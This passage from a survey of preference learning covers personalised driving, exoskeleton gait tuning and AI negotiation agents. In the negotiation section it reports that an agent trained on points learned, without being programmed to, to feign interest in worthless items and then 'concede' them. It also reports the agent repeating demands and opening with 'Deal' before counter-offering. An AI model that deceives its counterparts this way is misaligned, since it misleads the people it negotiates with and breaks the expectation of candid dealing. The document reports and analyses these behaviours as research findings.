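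Song and colleagues acknowledge that a single labeller may be biased and that they didn't measure whether other people would agree. Having several people label even a few hundred of the pairs would show how much agreement there is for a model to learn.

### Personalised driving

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tries to fit a car's driving to each person. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background and driving habits, then drove 20 scenarios in a simulator. One network learned to turn each person's answers into a list of numbers that matches that person's driving and differs from other people's. The driving network takes these numbers as input and gets a higher reward the more its actions resemble that person's. Someone new can therefore get a personalised car by filling in the questionnaire, without recording any driving.

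Ten evaluators compared recordings of the drivers with the car's imitation of their driving and rated the similarity from 1 to 10. The average ratings were 8.7 and 8.3 for two drivers in the training data, and 7.8 and 8.0 for two who weren't. An earlier method that adjusts the balance between speed and comfort scored between 3.5 and 6.2 for the same four drivers.

A questionnaire can predict an impressive amount about how a stranger drives. But the evaluators judged whether the car drove like the person, and Basu and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that the person would want a car that does. The natural follow-up is to have the drivers ride as passengers, without telling them which style is theirs, and ask which car they would use every day.

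*Drive My Way* also accepts instructions such as "I'm tired" or "I'm late for work", which are closer to a specification because they express what the passenger wants now. GPT-5 translates each instruction into weights on safety, efficiency and comfort, and experts review the results. Aggressive instructions produced a higher efficiency score than conservative ones (282 versus 237), but the car completed fewer routes successfully (67 versus 72 per cent). A passenger who says they are late probably doesn't realise that they are accepting a lower chance of completing the route successfully.

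### When rules override preferences

Designers limit what preferences can change so that a car doesn't learn from a few careless answers that collisions are acceptable. PDMS does this by multiplying scores, so a car that causes a crash or leaves the drivable area can score zero however much progress it makes. Chen and colleagues get a similar effect by adding the logarithms of scores, so that a near-zero safety score sharply lowers the total.

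This works well for collisions, which almost everyone agrees are bad, but less well for rules that good drivers sometimes break. Runsheng Xu and colleagues note that a car may reasonably go partly off the road to avoid an emergency, but PDMS would penalise it heavily for doing so. The lane-keeping rule has a milder form of the same fault. Yang and colleagues add that fixed rules often miss whether a lane change is natural or whether a car yields at the right time.

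Knox and colleagues say the lessons of their eight sanity checks for reward functions also apply to performance metrics. Unlike most of the driving rewards they tested, PDMS scores a crash below a parked car. A crash gets 0, and a car that stays safely parked gets (0 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.58. But a policy that crashed in some four-second scenes and drove perfectly in the rest would still have a higher average score than the parked car if it crashed in fewer than 42 per cent of scenes.

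This does little harm in DriveDPO's training, because the simulator computes each trajectory's outcome. On a real road, a car has to weigh the chance of a crash against progress, and a car that maximised its average PDMS would take far too much risk. People's comparisons could supply better weights for progress and comfort, but probably not for rare crashes, since few people can tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk by looking at two trajectories.

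### What a five-second clip leaves out

Raters who see five seconds of a trajectory can't tell whether a bold lane change leads to a missed exit or angers other drivers. They also can't feel the ride. Song and colleagues left comfort out of their analysis because it is subjective and hard to judge by looking. Ratings from passengers in real cars would capture comfort, but passengers can safely try only one trajectory at a time and will rarely experience the emergencies in Waymo's dataset.

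A passenger's preferences also affect other people on the road. In *Drive My Way*, an aggressive instruction lowers the time to collision that the safety reward requires, so a passenger in a hurry gets a faster trip partly because the car leaves smaller margins around others. Preset bounds limit how small those margins can get, but other road users, such as cyclists, haven't agreed to those bounds.

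*Anca Dragan Teaches Automated Vehicles a Lesson in Manners* (2017), a news item from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, reports that cars can go from too cautious to too aggressive as they get better at optimising for their own safety, efficiency and driving quality. To counter this, Dragan and her co-workers added a term to the car's objective for courtesy to other drivers. Someone still has to decide how to weigh that courtesy against the passenger's time, which is a small example of the general problem of combining conflicting wishes.

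Rater scores could cover part of this with little extra work. Labellers could watch the same five seconds from the position of the pedestrian or the driver behind and score the trajectory again.

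## How does an exoskeleton learn which way of walking its wearer prefers?

An exoskeleton is a motorised frame strapped to the legs, and its wearer feels each way of walking in their own body, unlike the raters who scored five-second driving clips. Atalante, built by the company Wandercraft, has 12 motorised joints and can do the walking for people whose legs are paralysed. Lighter models add a push at the hip or ankle for people who can already walk.

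The wearer's answers are probably more trustworthy because the wearer feels every option, but this also makes them slow to collect. A gait has many parameters, such as step length, step duration and how far the pelvis tilts. Six parameters with ten values each give a million gaits, and trying 30 of them takes about an hour. There is also no sensor for comfort, so a program can't measure it and adjust the gait to match.

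Some of those gaits would make the wearer fall, so Atalante's engineers compute a library of stable gaits in advance. The learning algorithm chooses only from this library, regardless of the wearer's answers.

### Measuring breath or asking the wearer

The standard way to tune an exoskeleton is to minimise metabolic cost, the energy the wearer uses to walk. The wearer breathes into a mask while a program tries different settings. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain that this is slow because the body takes a while to respond to a new setting and the measurements are noisy. The long sessions are tiring, and in *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that fatigue limits the use of such methods with patients.

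It is also unclear how much wearers care about the result. *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?* (Medrano, Thomas and Rouse, 2022) reports that exoskeletons had consistently made walking 10 to 15 per cent more efficient but remained confined to the laboratory. Rouse gives a possible reason in the University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station* (2023): "People are actually very insensitive to changes in their own metabolic rate".

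Metabolic cost isn't a sensible target for Atalante, because the motors do the walking. Comparisons work for both kinds of device and don't require a breathing mask. The wearer weighs comfort, balance and effort and gives one answer, but that answer doesn't show which factor decided it.

### CoSpar, step by step

Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, tuned Atalante with an algorithm called CoSpar. It gives every gait in the library an unknown utility f, and describes its beliefs about f with a Gaussian process, so gaits with similar parameters get similar estimates. It then repeats these steps:

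1. Draw one complete utility function at random from the current beliefs.
2. Have the wearer walk with the gait that scores highest under that function.
3. Ask whether this gait was better or worse than the previous one. The wearer can also say "no preference".
4. Ask for a suggestion, such as a slightly longer step. Record the suggested gait as preferred to the one the wearer has just tried.
5. Update the beliefs.

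The update needs a human model. CoSpar assumes that the wearer senses each gait's utility with a random error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of √2σ, which gives the probit likelihood:

P(wearer prefers a to b) = Φ([f(a) − f(b)] / (√2σ))

Φ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below the given value. The wearer says a is better than b 76 per cent of the time if it is better by σ, and 92 per cent of the time if it is better by 2σ.

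The random draw in the first step, known as posterior sampling, determines how widely CoSpar explores. CoSpar tries each gait about as often as its estimated probability of being the best. Early on, almost any gait could be the best, so the trials vary widely. Later, they concentrate on the gaits the wearer seems to prefer, so the wearer also tries fewer unpleasant ones.

Unlike a comparison, a suggestion shows which way to change the gait. Suggestions always improved learning in simulations. But a wearer who asks for a longer step hasn't walked with one yet, so CoSpar can give suggestions less weight than comparisons.

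Three able-bodied people tested CoSpar with 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. Each tried 20 gaits and decided when to end each trial. They compared each gait only with the one before, because people had trouble remembering more than two at once. After five trials, CoSpar had narrowed the preferred step length to a fairly small range.

At the end, each person walked with the step lengths that had the highest, middling and lowest estimated utility, without knowing which was which. All three people ranked the step lengths in the order that the model predicted, which would happen one time in 216 if they were guessing. One of them then repeated the procedure with two parameters, once with step length and duration and once with step length and width, and the rankings were again consistent with the model.

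CoSpar evidently learned something real about each person's preferences. The test was easy, though, because the gaits came from the top, middle and bottom of the person's scale. A harder test would have compared the chosen step length with slightly shorter and longer ones.

### Six parameters, one line at a time

CoSpar updates its beliefs about the whole library after every answer. The computation grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so it is slow with four and infeasible with five or more. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) solved this with LineCoSpar, which searches along one line at a time.

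The line passes through the gait that currently looks best, in a random direction. Moving along it might lengthen the step, shorten its duration and widen the stance together. LineCoSpar considers only the points on this line and the gaits the wearer has already tried or suggested. It chooses among them by posterior sampling, collects an answer and a suggestion, and draws a new line through whichever gait now looks best. By the 30th trial it has at most 58 tried or suggested gaits to keep track of, plus the points on the line, however many parameters describe a gait. LineCoSpar also replaces the bell curve in the human model with the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives surprising answers a higher probability. This worked better in the researchers' tests.

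Six able-bodied people who had never used an exoskeleton each tried 30 gaits that varied in six parameters. Then, without being told that anything had changed, they each compared the gait LineCoSpar had chosen with four random ones. Four people preferred the chosen gait every time, one preferred it three times out of four, and one preferred it only once. As a group, they preferred it in 20 of 24 comparisons, far more than expected by chance. The evidence for any one person is weak, since someone with no preference would pick the chosen gait all four times in one case out of 16.

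Step lengths in the chosen gaits ran from 8.4 to 17.7 centimetres, nearly the whole permitted range. The tallest person got the shortest step, so setting step length by height would have worked badly here. The University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* similarly reports that height and weight had no effect on the settings people preferred for an ankle device.

Tucker and colleagues looked for a mechanical rule behind the choices. One person preferred gaits in which the pressure under the feet closely followed the body's centre of mass, as it does in slow, careful walking. Another preferred gaits that let the two move well apart. A formula that rewards the careful kind of stability predicted all of the first person's choices, while a formula for the more dynamic kind predicted only 12.5 per cent. Tucker and colleagues treat this person as the only exception,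 but their own figures show that the careful formula also predicted a second person's choices better (75 per cent against 37.5). Either way, no single hand-written formula would have suited all six people.

### Finding the best gait or mapping them all

An optimiser such as CoSpar learns a lot about the gaits near the wearer's favourite and little about the rest. That is fine for setting up one device for one person, but it is a poor basis for explaining why people like certain gaits or predicting which gaits they would accept if their favourite were unavailable.

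Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, set out to learn the whole preference landscape, meaning the utility of every gait that the wearer finds tolerable. As well as comparing each gait with the previous one, the wearer gives it an ordinal label:

- Very bad: it feels so unsafe or uncomfortable that the wearer never wants to repeat it.
- Bad: the wearer dislikes it but doesn't feel unsafe or uncomfortable.
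- Neutral: the wearer would be willing to try it again.
- Good: the wearer would happily walk this way for a long time.

A choice among four labels gives up to two bits of information, while a comparison between two gaits gives at most one. Labels are noisier, because the wearer has to remember all the earlier gaits to use them consistently. Comparisons add detail about gaits that share a label.

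The "very bad" gaits form a region of avoidance. ROIAL considers a gait only if:

estimated utility + λ × uncertainty > threshold for "very bad"

A positive λ makes the algorithm more likely to accept unfamiliar gaits. This would be reckless if one bad trial could be catastrophic, but the researchers judged an occasional unpleasant gait tolerable. ROIAL then chooses, from the gaits that pass, the one whose label and comparison together offer the greatest expected information gain, the same measure that other robots use to choose questions.

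This example shows how the two methods differ. Suppose the wearer labels gaits without error, calling a gait very bad if its utility is below −1, bad if it is from −1 to 0, neutral if it is from 0 to 1 and good if it is above 1. The learner has estimates for three gaits, which for simplicity are independent. The last row includes only the information in the label.

| | Favourite so far | Close rival | Little-explored gait |
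|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated utility | 1.0 ± 0.3 | 0.8 ± 0.3 | −0.5 ± 0.8 |
| Chance that posterior sampling tries it next | 66% | 31% | 3% |
| Expected information from its label (bits) | 1.0 | 0.85 | 1.7 |

Posterior sampling rarely tries the third gait, because it is unlikely to be the best. An algorithm meant to map the wearer's preferences should try it next, because its label is the hardest to predict. At λ = 0.45 the gait passes the filter, since −0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 is −0.14. If later answers moved the estimate to −1.2 ± 0.3, the sum would be about −1.07 and the algorithm would not try that gait.

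Three non-disabled people tested ROIAL on Atalante. The 1,750 possible gaits varied in step length, step duration, and the roll and pitch of the pelvis. Each person tried 30 of them for training, which is less than 2 per cent, and then 10 more to check the model. Most predicted labels were within one category of the label the person gave.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because Li and colleagues spared the wearers by leaving out of the check any gaits that the model expected to be very bad. A model that called every gait "neutral" would therefore have been within one category except when a wearer unexpectedly found a gait very bad.

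The maps still show that all three people strongly disliked gaits with the least pelvis roll or the least pitch, though their preferences for step length and duration differed. Step duration and roll mattered most to the two people with exoskeleton experience, while pitch mattered most to the newcomer. That could be an effect of practice or just individual variation.

### Tuning a device that only helps

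With lighter exoskeletons, the wearer does the walking and the motors add torque, or turning force, during each step. The learning algorithm tunes that torque. In *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (2023), Ung Hee Lee, Rouse and others tuned four settings: the peak torque, its timing, how the torque rises before the peak, and how it falls afterwards. They first trained a neural network on the preferences of earlier users. An evolutionary algorithm then produced variations on promising settings, the network ranked them, and the wearer compared the top one with their current favourite. The next round built on whichever one the wearer preferred.

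Wearers settled on a setting after 43 comparisons on average. They then preferred it to random settings 88 per cent of the time. (The university's account gives 14 participants, while the published dataset covers 13, with three runs each.)

However, beating random settings is a weak test of personalisation. The network had learned from other people, so it could have passed by finding a setting that nearly everybody likes. Testing each wearer's setting against another wearer's would show how much the 43 comparisons added.

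*Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator* describes one person who went through a search for the most comfortable prosthesis settings. The person then ranked the settings the search had found, the settings it had started from and a generic controller, and liked the starting settings best. One case can't show how often this happens, but few of the exoskeleton trials would have detected it.

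Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, did compare people's preferred torques with closer alternatives. Eight healthy people made 12 comparisons each, walking for 20 seconds with each option, and their choices stayed consistent when the researchers later offered altered versions of their preferred torque. People tended to choose torques that worked with their own movement rather than against it. The reward was linear in six features of the torque, so it could not have put a wearer's favourite in the middle of a feature's range, the same problem that made the mini-golf robot always aim near the corners. The preferred time for the peak backward push on the thigh averaged 10.9 per cent of the way through a stride, in a permitted range of 10 to 20. Wearers may really like an early push, but this result may also come from the linear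 reward.

A Gaussian process avoids this restriction. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used one to tune six settings of a hip exoskeleton in 20 rounds, with no data from earlier users. In each round the wearer compares two combinations of settings, the model updates its estimates, and the search concentrates on the more promising combinations. The learned settings agreed with wearers' preferences in 90.7 per cent of the validation tests. They also reduced metabolic rate by about 15 per cent compared with walking unassisted, both on a treadmill and outdoors. Ramella and colleagues asked for only 12 comparisons with six features, and other methods took 50 rounds for four settings or 12 for two. But researchers stop and test their searches in different ways, so these numbers are only roughly comparable.

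### Eleven minutes with a thumbstick

Schäfer and colleagues let 11 people with no exoskeleton experience adjust a hip exoskeleton by remote control as they walked, instead of using a learning algorithm. Four settings determined when in each stride the motors pushed the thigh forwards or backwards. People stopped when they were satisfied, after 10.9 minutes on average and 16.2 at most. This was a quarter of the time it took in an earlier study to tune two settings based on metabolic energy use.

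Walking with the preferred settings took 16.6 per cent less energy than walking with the motors set to zero torque. Allowing for the weight of the device, the researchers estimate a saving of about 13 per cent compared with not wearing it. The wearers had tuned the settings by what felt right, and they saved about as much energy as wearers in other hip exoskeleton studies.

The experiment had no group that walked with a standard setting, so we can't tell how much of the energy saving came from personal tuning. Moving any one of the four timings by up to 8 per cent of a stride made no significant difference to energy use. Much of the saving may therefore have come from having roughly suitable assistance. But people's preferred timings differed by up to 22.5 per cent of a stride, so a standard setting might have been far from what some of them preferred.

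The participants also searched rather unsystematically. They almost always changed one timing at a time, and some explored only one side of the starting value. An algorithm that proposes settings would fix this, and Schäfer and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches.

A short questionnaire measured people's sense of agency, the feeling of being in control of one's own movements. On a scale from 0 to 1, agency averaged 0.80 with the motors at zero torque and 0.49 with the settings people had just chosen as their favourite. This may be because the researchers fixed the peak torque at 12 newton-metres, so people could choose the timing of the push but couldn't make it gentler. Their choices show only which timing they preferred, and some of them might have given up part of the energy saving to feel more in control of their legs. The drop in agency may also shrink with practice, since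 nobody had worn the device before that day.

### Preferences that depend on speed and practice

Most of these trials took place at one speed on one day. In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, Baek, Park and Kim (2026) had six healthy people try 101 settings of an ankle exoskeleton at each of three walking speeds. At higher speeds, people tended to prefer stronger assistance that peaked earlier in the stride. In another study, with an elbow device, people also tended to prefer stronger assistance after tiring exercise.

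Asking about every speed from scratch would tire the wearer, so Baek and colleagues fitted one Gaussian process to settings and speeds together. An answer at one speed then also informs the estimates at nearby speeds, though less strongly. With five trials per speed, the estimated landscapes had a correlation of 0.72 with those learned from all the data, compared with 0.64 when the model treated each speed separately. Separate models would have needed about eight trials per speed to do as well. In simulations where preferences had little in common between conditions, sharing information across conditions made the estimates worse.

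The researchers calculated all this from recorded answers, so nobody has yet worn a device tuned in this way. Their data are also more consistent than a clinic's would be, because participants whose comparisons contradicted their ratings had to repeat both until the answers agreed.

A wearer's preferences can also change with practice. Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022), in *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, studied how preferences change with exposure to an ankle device and with walking speed. The body adapts as well, and Schäfer and colleagues cite a study in which training kept bringing significant energy savings until people had done about 109 minutes of assisted walking, spread over several days. The LineCoSpar wearers had an hour. Settings learned in a first session may describe what a beginner finds least alarming, so wearers should probably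 be asked again after a week. This could be quick, because the University of Michigan team found that people who had spent a couple of hours discovering what they liked could find it again on a touchscreen within a couple of minutes.

### When comfort and benefit part

The settings people prefer don't always save the most energy. In Schäfer and colleagues' trial, the motors pushed the thigh back and then pulled it forward, and wearers preferred this switch to come 5.5 to 11.6 per cent of a stride later than the timings that earlier studies found to minimise metabolic energy use. Comfort may explain the difference, but the trial started with an even later switch, so some wearers may have stopped adjusting too soon.

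For a healthy person on a long walk, it seems right to prioritise comfort over saving energy, because they can feel a badly timed push but not a small difference in energy use. Saving energy might matter more for someone who tires so easily that a difference of a few per cent determines whether they can get to the shops.

Rehabilitation is harder because a physiotherapist may want a patient to put more weight on a weak leg, while the patient consistently prefers the gait that spares it. The patient's comparisons would then be good evidence of what is comfortable today, but a bad guide to what will help them walk in six months. Joint damage raises a similar problem because it can build up for years before it hurts. A clinic could let the physiotherapist restrict the range of gaits and let the patient choose within it, much as Atalante's library already restricts the choice to stable gaits.

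None of the trials above measured whether learned preferences help patients recover. The people who tested CoSpar, LineCoSpar and ROIAL could all walk unaided, although Atalante is meant for people who can't. The LineCoSpar paper says that people with paraplegia will probably have different preferences, and the ROIAL paper says that firm conclusions require testing with them. Some of those patients have little feeling in their legs. They can judge whether a gait feels balanced, but they may not notice a strap rubbing their skin raw, and a learner that relies on their comparisons wouldn't detect it either.

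## What do preference models contribute to negotiation?

A negotiator often has a reason to hide what they want, unlike an exoskeleton's wearer, who has no reason to mislead the device about which gait feels best. The other side can use a negotiator's preferences against them. For example, a seller who learns that a buyer loves a car is unlikely to lower the price.

Negotiation needs both uses of preference learning. An agent that bargains for someone has to know what the other side values to predict what they will accept. It also has to know what its principal, the person it acts for, wants it to achieve and how they want it to behave. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain for a user, starts from the duties the law places on human agents, which a target price doesn't express: acting loyally, staying within their authority, keeping the principal's confidences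 and dealing candidly.

### Dividing a book, two hats and three balls

Much of the research uses a small game that Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Deal or No Deal?* Two players see the same pool of books, hats and balls and chat about how to divide it. Each player has private point values for the items, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each. If they don't agree, both get nothing.

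Suppose the pool is one book, two hats and three balls. Player A values them at 4, 3 and 0 points each, and player B at 1, 0 and 3. If the players ignore these values and split the items evenly, A might take the book, a hat and a ball. A then gets 7 points, and B gets 6 from the other hat and two balls. If A instead takes the book and both hats and B takes all the balls, A gets 10 and B gets 9. Both do better because each gives up only items that the other values more.

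The second split is Pareto-optimal, which means neither player could do better without the other doing worse. To find it, at least one of them has to learn something about the other's values.

### What one offer reveals

An opponent model is a negotiator's estimate of what the other party values. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, build one by Bayesian inference, much as a robot infers a reward from someone's actions. They use the other party's remarks as well as its offers:

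P(h | offer, remark) ∝ P(h) × P(offer | h) × P(remark | h)

P(offer | h) ∝ exp(−[U(offer; h) − u′]² / 2σ²)

Here h is one candidate for the other party's values, and U is what the offer would be worth to that party if h were right. The model assumes negotiators ask for a lot at first and gradually concede, so u′ is the value they should be aiming for in this round. A language model turns each remark into a simple signal, such as "prefers the balls". The probability of that signal is the balls' share of the total weight under h.

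In the example, suppose A considers three candidates for B's values equally likely. B opens by asking for the book and all three balls, then says the balls matter most. With u′ = 10 and σ = 3, A's estimates change as follows.

| | Mostly balls | Mostly hats | Mostly the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each book, hat and ball | 1, 0, 3 | 1, 3, 1 | 7, 0, 1 |
| What B's offer would be worth to B | 10 | 4 | 10 |
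| Probability after the offer | 47% | 6% | 47% |
| Balls' share of the total value | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Probability after the remark | 73% | 3% | 24% |

The offer makes it unlikely that B mostly wants hats. It doesn't distinguish between the other two candidates, because either kind of player would ask for the book and the balls. Most of the evidence for telling those two apart comes from the remark. A can now propose to keep the book and the hats, with a 73 per cent chance that this gives B 9 points. If B refuses, A should suspect that B wants the book.

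### Agents trained only on points

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 of these conversations between people and trained a neural network to imitate them. The imitator wrote fluently but gave in too easily, so they tried two ways of making it pursue points. One was reinforcement learning, in which the agent practised against a fixed copy of the imitator. The other was planning ahead. Before each message, the agent generated ten candidates, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the one with the best average result. Both methods use predictions of how people respond to decide what to do.

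They then had the agents negotiate with people. The scores count a failed negotiation as zero.

| Agent | Agent's score | Person's score | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning ahead | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

Against the imitator, the agent that used both methods reached a deal 94.4 per cent of the time and scored 8.3 points to the imitator's 4.2. Against people, it scored slightly more than they did but no more than the imitator had, and people scored 1.6 points less against it than against the imitator.

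Lewis and colleagues found that their negotiating agent tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. This worked on the model that imitated people, but many real people preferred to walk away with nothing. The model predicted replies to ordinary messages reasonably well, but its training data presumably contained too few repeated demands for it to predict how people respond to them.

The agent also tended to begin a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. In the human conversations, messages that begin this way usually come at the end, so the agent would have predicted that its partner would accept. But people write "Deal" because they have already agreed, and writing it earlier doesn't make the other person agree.

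The agent also feigned interest in items that were worthless to it and then "conceded" them. In one conversation, it asked for everything except a ball, although only the hats were worth anything to it. It then gave up four books, took both hats and scored all 10 points. Nobody had programmed this tactic, and the people it learned from had generally been honest.

### A better practice partner

Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, blamed the badgering on the practice partner. They call the learning agent Alice and her partner Bob. When Alice tries something that Bob has never seen, he can't respond sensibly, so she never finds out that it was a bad idea. Their method improves both of them:

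1. Alice practises against Bob and learns from her points.
2. The program finds the negotiations in which Alice made the moves that Bob's model considers least likely.
3. An expert takes Bob's side in those negotiations and plays them to the end.
4. Bob retrains on the expert's responses, and Alice practises against the new Bob.

This works like an active query, because the expert spends time on the cases that Bob understands least. In the experiments, the "expert" was another imitation network, trained on better data than Bob was.

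The researchers had 101 people negotiate with the resulting agent and several other agents. The resulting agent reached more deals than an agent trained only on points, and more of its deals were Pareto-optimal. It also won more points relative to its partner than an agent trained by alternating between reinforcement learning and imitation. All the agents still scored lower than the people they faced.

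Kwon and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, adding a bonus to the reward whenever a deal was Pareto-optimal. The agent reached more deals, but a smaller share of them were Pareto-optimal. The researchers suspect that a yes-or-no bonus at the end of a conversation gives the agent too little to learn from.

Pareto-optimality is also a weak standard. In one simulated negotiation, the new Alice took 9 points and left her partner with 2. That deal is Pareto-optimal because any improvement for the partner would have left Alice with less. With the same items, the alternating agent reached a 7–6 split, while the points-only agent kept demanding everything until the talks failed.

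When asked which agents they would like to represent them in a similar negotiation, people favoured the new agent and the alternating agent, although the alternating agent had won fewer points than the points-only agent. They had just faced these agents as opponents, so they may have liked the ones that were easy to deal with. But people could plausibly want more from a representative than points.

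### Telling an agent how to negotiate

A parent fighting for a living wage may want a stubborn agent in a salary negotiation, while a new recruit who wants to get on with the company may prefer a flexible one. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Reward Design with Language Models* and note that a reward function for a "versatile" negotiator isn't straightforward to write. They used a language model as the judge instead.

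The principal supplies three example negotiations, each labelled yes or no for whether Alice showed the desired style, with a short explanation. After every practice negotiation, the program gives these examples and the new transcript to the judge, a version of GPT-3, and asks whether Alice was, for example, versatile. The program converts the answer into a reward of 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no", and uses these rewards to train Alice by reinforcement learning.

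To check the judge, the researchers defined four styles exactly and did not show it the definitions. Alice is versatile if she never repeats a proposal, stubborn if she keeps repeating the same one, competitive if she gets more points than Bob, and a push-over if she gets fewer.

| | Judge's labels correct | Agent shows the right style |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 90% | 80% |
| Conventional classifier, same three examples | 50% | 33% |
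| Reward computed from the exact definition | – | 84% |

The classifier would have needed hundreds more labelled examples to match the language model. The agents also differed as hoped. The push-over finished about three points behind Bob on average and always reached a deal, while the competitive agent finished about three points ahead and reached a deal 88 per cent of the time.

In a pilot study, ten people picked one of these four styles, without seeing its definition, or named one of their own, and then labelled three negotiations. They rated the agent trained on their labels 3.7 out of 5 for how well it matched their style, compared with 1.6 for an agent trained on the opposite labels. An agent with no particular style would have been a harder comparison. No single style would have represented all ten people, since four wanted something like "polite" or "considerate", four wanted something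 like "stubborn" or "ambitious", and two chose "versatile".

The judge's answer was the only reward, so a versatile agent had no direct incentive to get a good deal. A usable system would need to reward both style and outcome, and someone would have to decide how many points a considerate style is worth.

Current language models can follow a negotiating style from a description, without extra training. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for the company's employees. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace*, 69 employees took part, and Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate.

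VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that agents running on a stronger model sold items for $2.68 more on average and bought them for $2.45 less, and that the people with weaker agents didn't clearly notice. A person's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that their agent has bargained well, since people rarely see the deal a better agent would have got.

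### Knowing the other side's priorities without gaining from it

A more accurate opponent model may produce better deals. Konishi and colleagues tested their Bayesian model in simulated talks between six parties about building a sports facility. Only three of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone. When all six parties used the model, 62 per cent of the talks ended in full agreement, compared with 37 per cent when the language models negotiated without explicit estimates. A version that used offers but ignored remarks reached 56 per cent.

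The researchers also tried giving a model only to the party leading the talks. The error in the table is the average squared difference between the leader's estimates and the true values.

| Leader's method | Estimation error | Full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Offers and remarks | 159 | 46% |
| Offers only | 189 | 45% |
| Language model guesses the values | 163 | 40% |

Average accuracy was a poor guide to success in negotiation. The least accurate method did almost as well as the most accurate one, and the language model's guesses led to the fewest agreements despite their low error. Konishi and colleagues suggest that it helps to be about equally accurate for every party, since all of them must agree to a deal.

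Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) studied this gap in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. Two language-model agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, colour and warranty. In some conditions, one or both received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition and read the agents' written reasoning to see what they believed. By the middle of a negotiation, the informed agents' beliefs were more than 70 per cent accurate.

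Telling an agent what the other side wanted did little to help that agent. On a scale where 0 is the point at which an agent would walk away and 1 is its ideal deal, telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's result by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal also rose, from 13 to 22 per cent. Telling the buyer what the seller wanted made almost no difference to either side's result.

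The sellers mostly used what they knew to please the buyer. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who conceded on the model or interior didn't get a noticeably higher price. This is as if A, in the game with the hats and balls, learned that B would like the book and handed it over without asking for anything. The final price depended mainly on the first price mentioned, and only weakly on how much either side cared about price.

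Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. With this template, informed agents failed to reach a deal 20 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent without it, and their deals were no more efficient. Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the agents can describe a sensible trade but can't plan a series of them.

When both sides had the information, their deals were closer to Pareto-optimal, so together they gained a little. But a seller's principal would still have been better off with a less informed agent. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in bargaining over a single price. Agents that knew the other side's limit made less aggressive opening offers, conceded more and did not get better prices.

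Cosentino and colleagues used models from 2025, and newer ones may plan better. Language models are already good at reaching deals. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 supply-chain negotiations with nine models. The models reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of them and captured 95.4 per cent of the available gains. But they took about three rounds, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and lost between 21 and 34 per cent of those gains to the delay.

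### Training on economic surplus

If agents know enough but bargain badly, one answer is to train them on the result. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a fairly small language model to buy products from another language model. The reward for a deal was:

R = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

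When the budget exceeds the seller's cost, a buyer earns 0 for paying its whole budget and 1 for pushing the price down to the seller's cost. Walking away also earns 0, and offering more than the budget earns −1. The penalty matters because it makes overbidding worse than walking away. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes an agent that became less selective during reinforcement learning because its reward was zero both for sensibly walking away and for accepting a losing deal.

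Liu and colleagues' buyer first learned to open with very low offers, then raised them when sellers began to walk away. Later it became aggressive again, but with more persuasive messages, and still closed about 90 per cent of feasible deals. On new products, its average reward was 0.77, compared with 0.40 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 and 0.01 for the same model before training. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer earned 0.41, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5.4 as the buyer, although it closed fewer deals (75 per cent against 91).

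Training on outcomes can therefore turn a weak bargainer into a tough one, at least on price. The buyer negotiated only the price, so it never had to trade one term for another, which Cosentino and colleagues' agents struggled to do.

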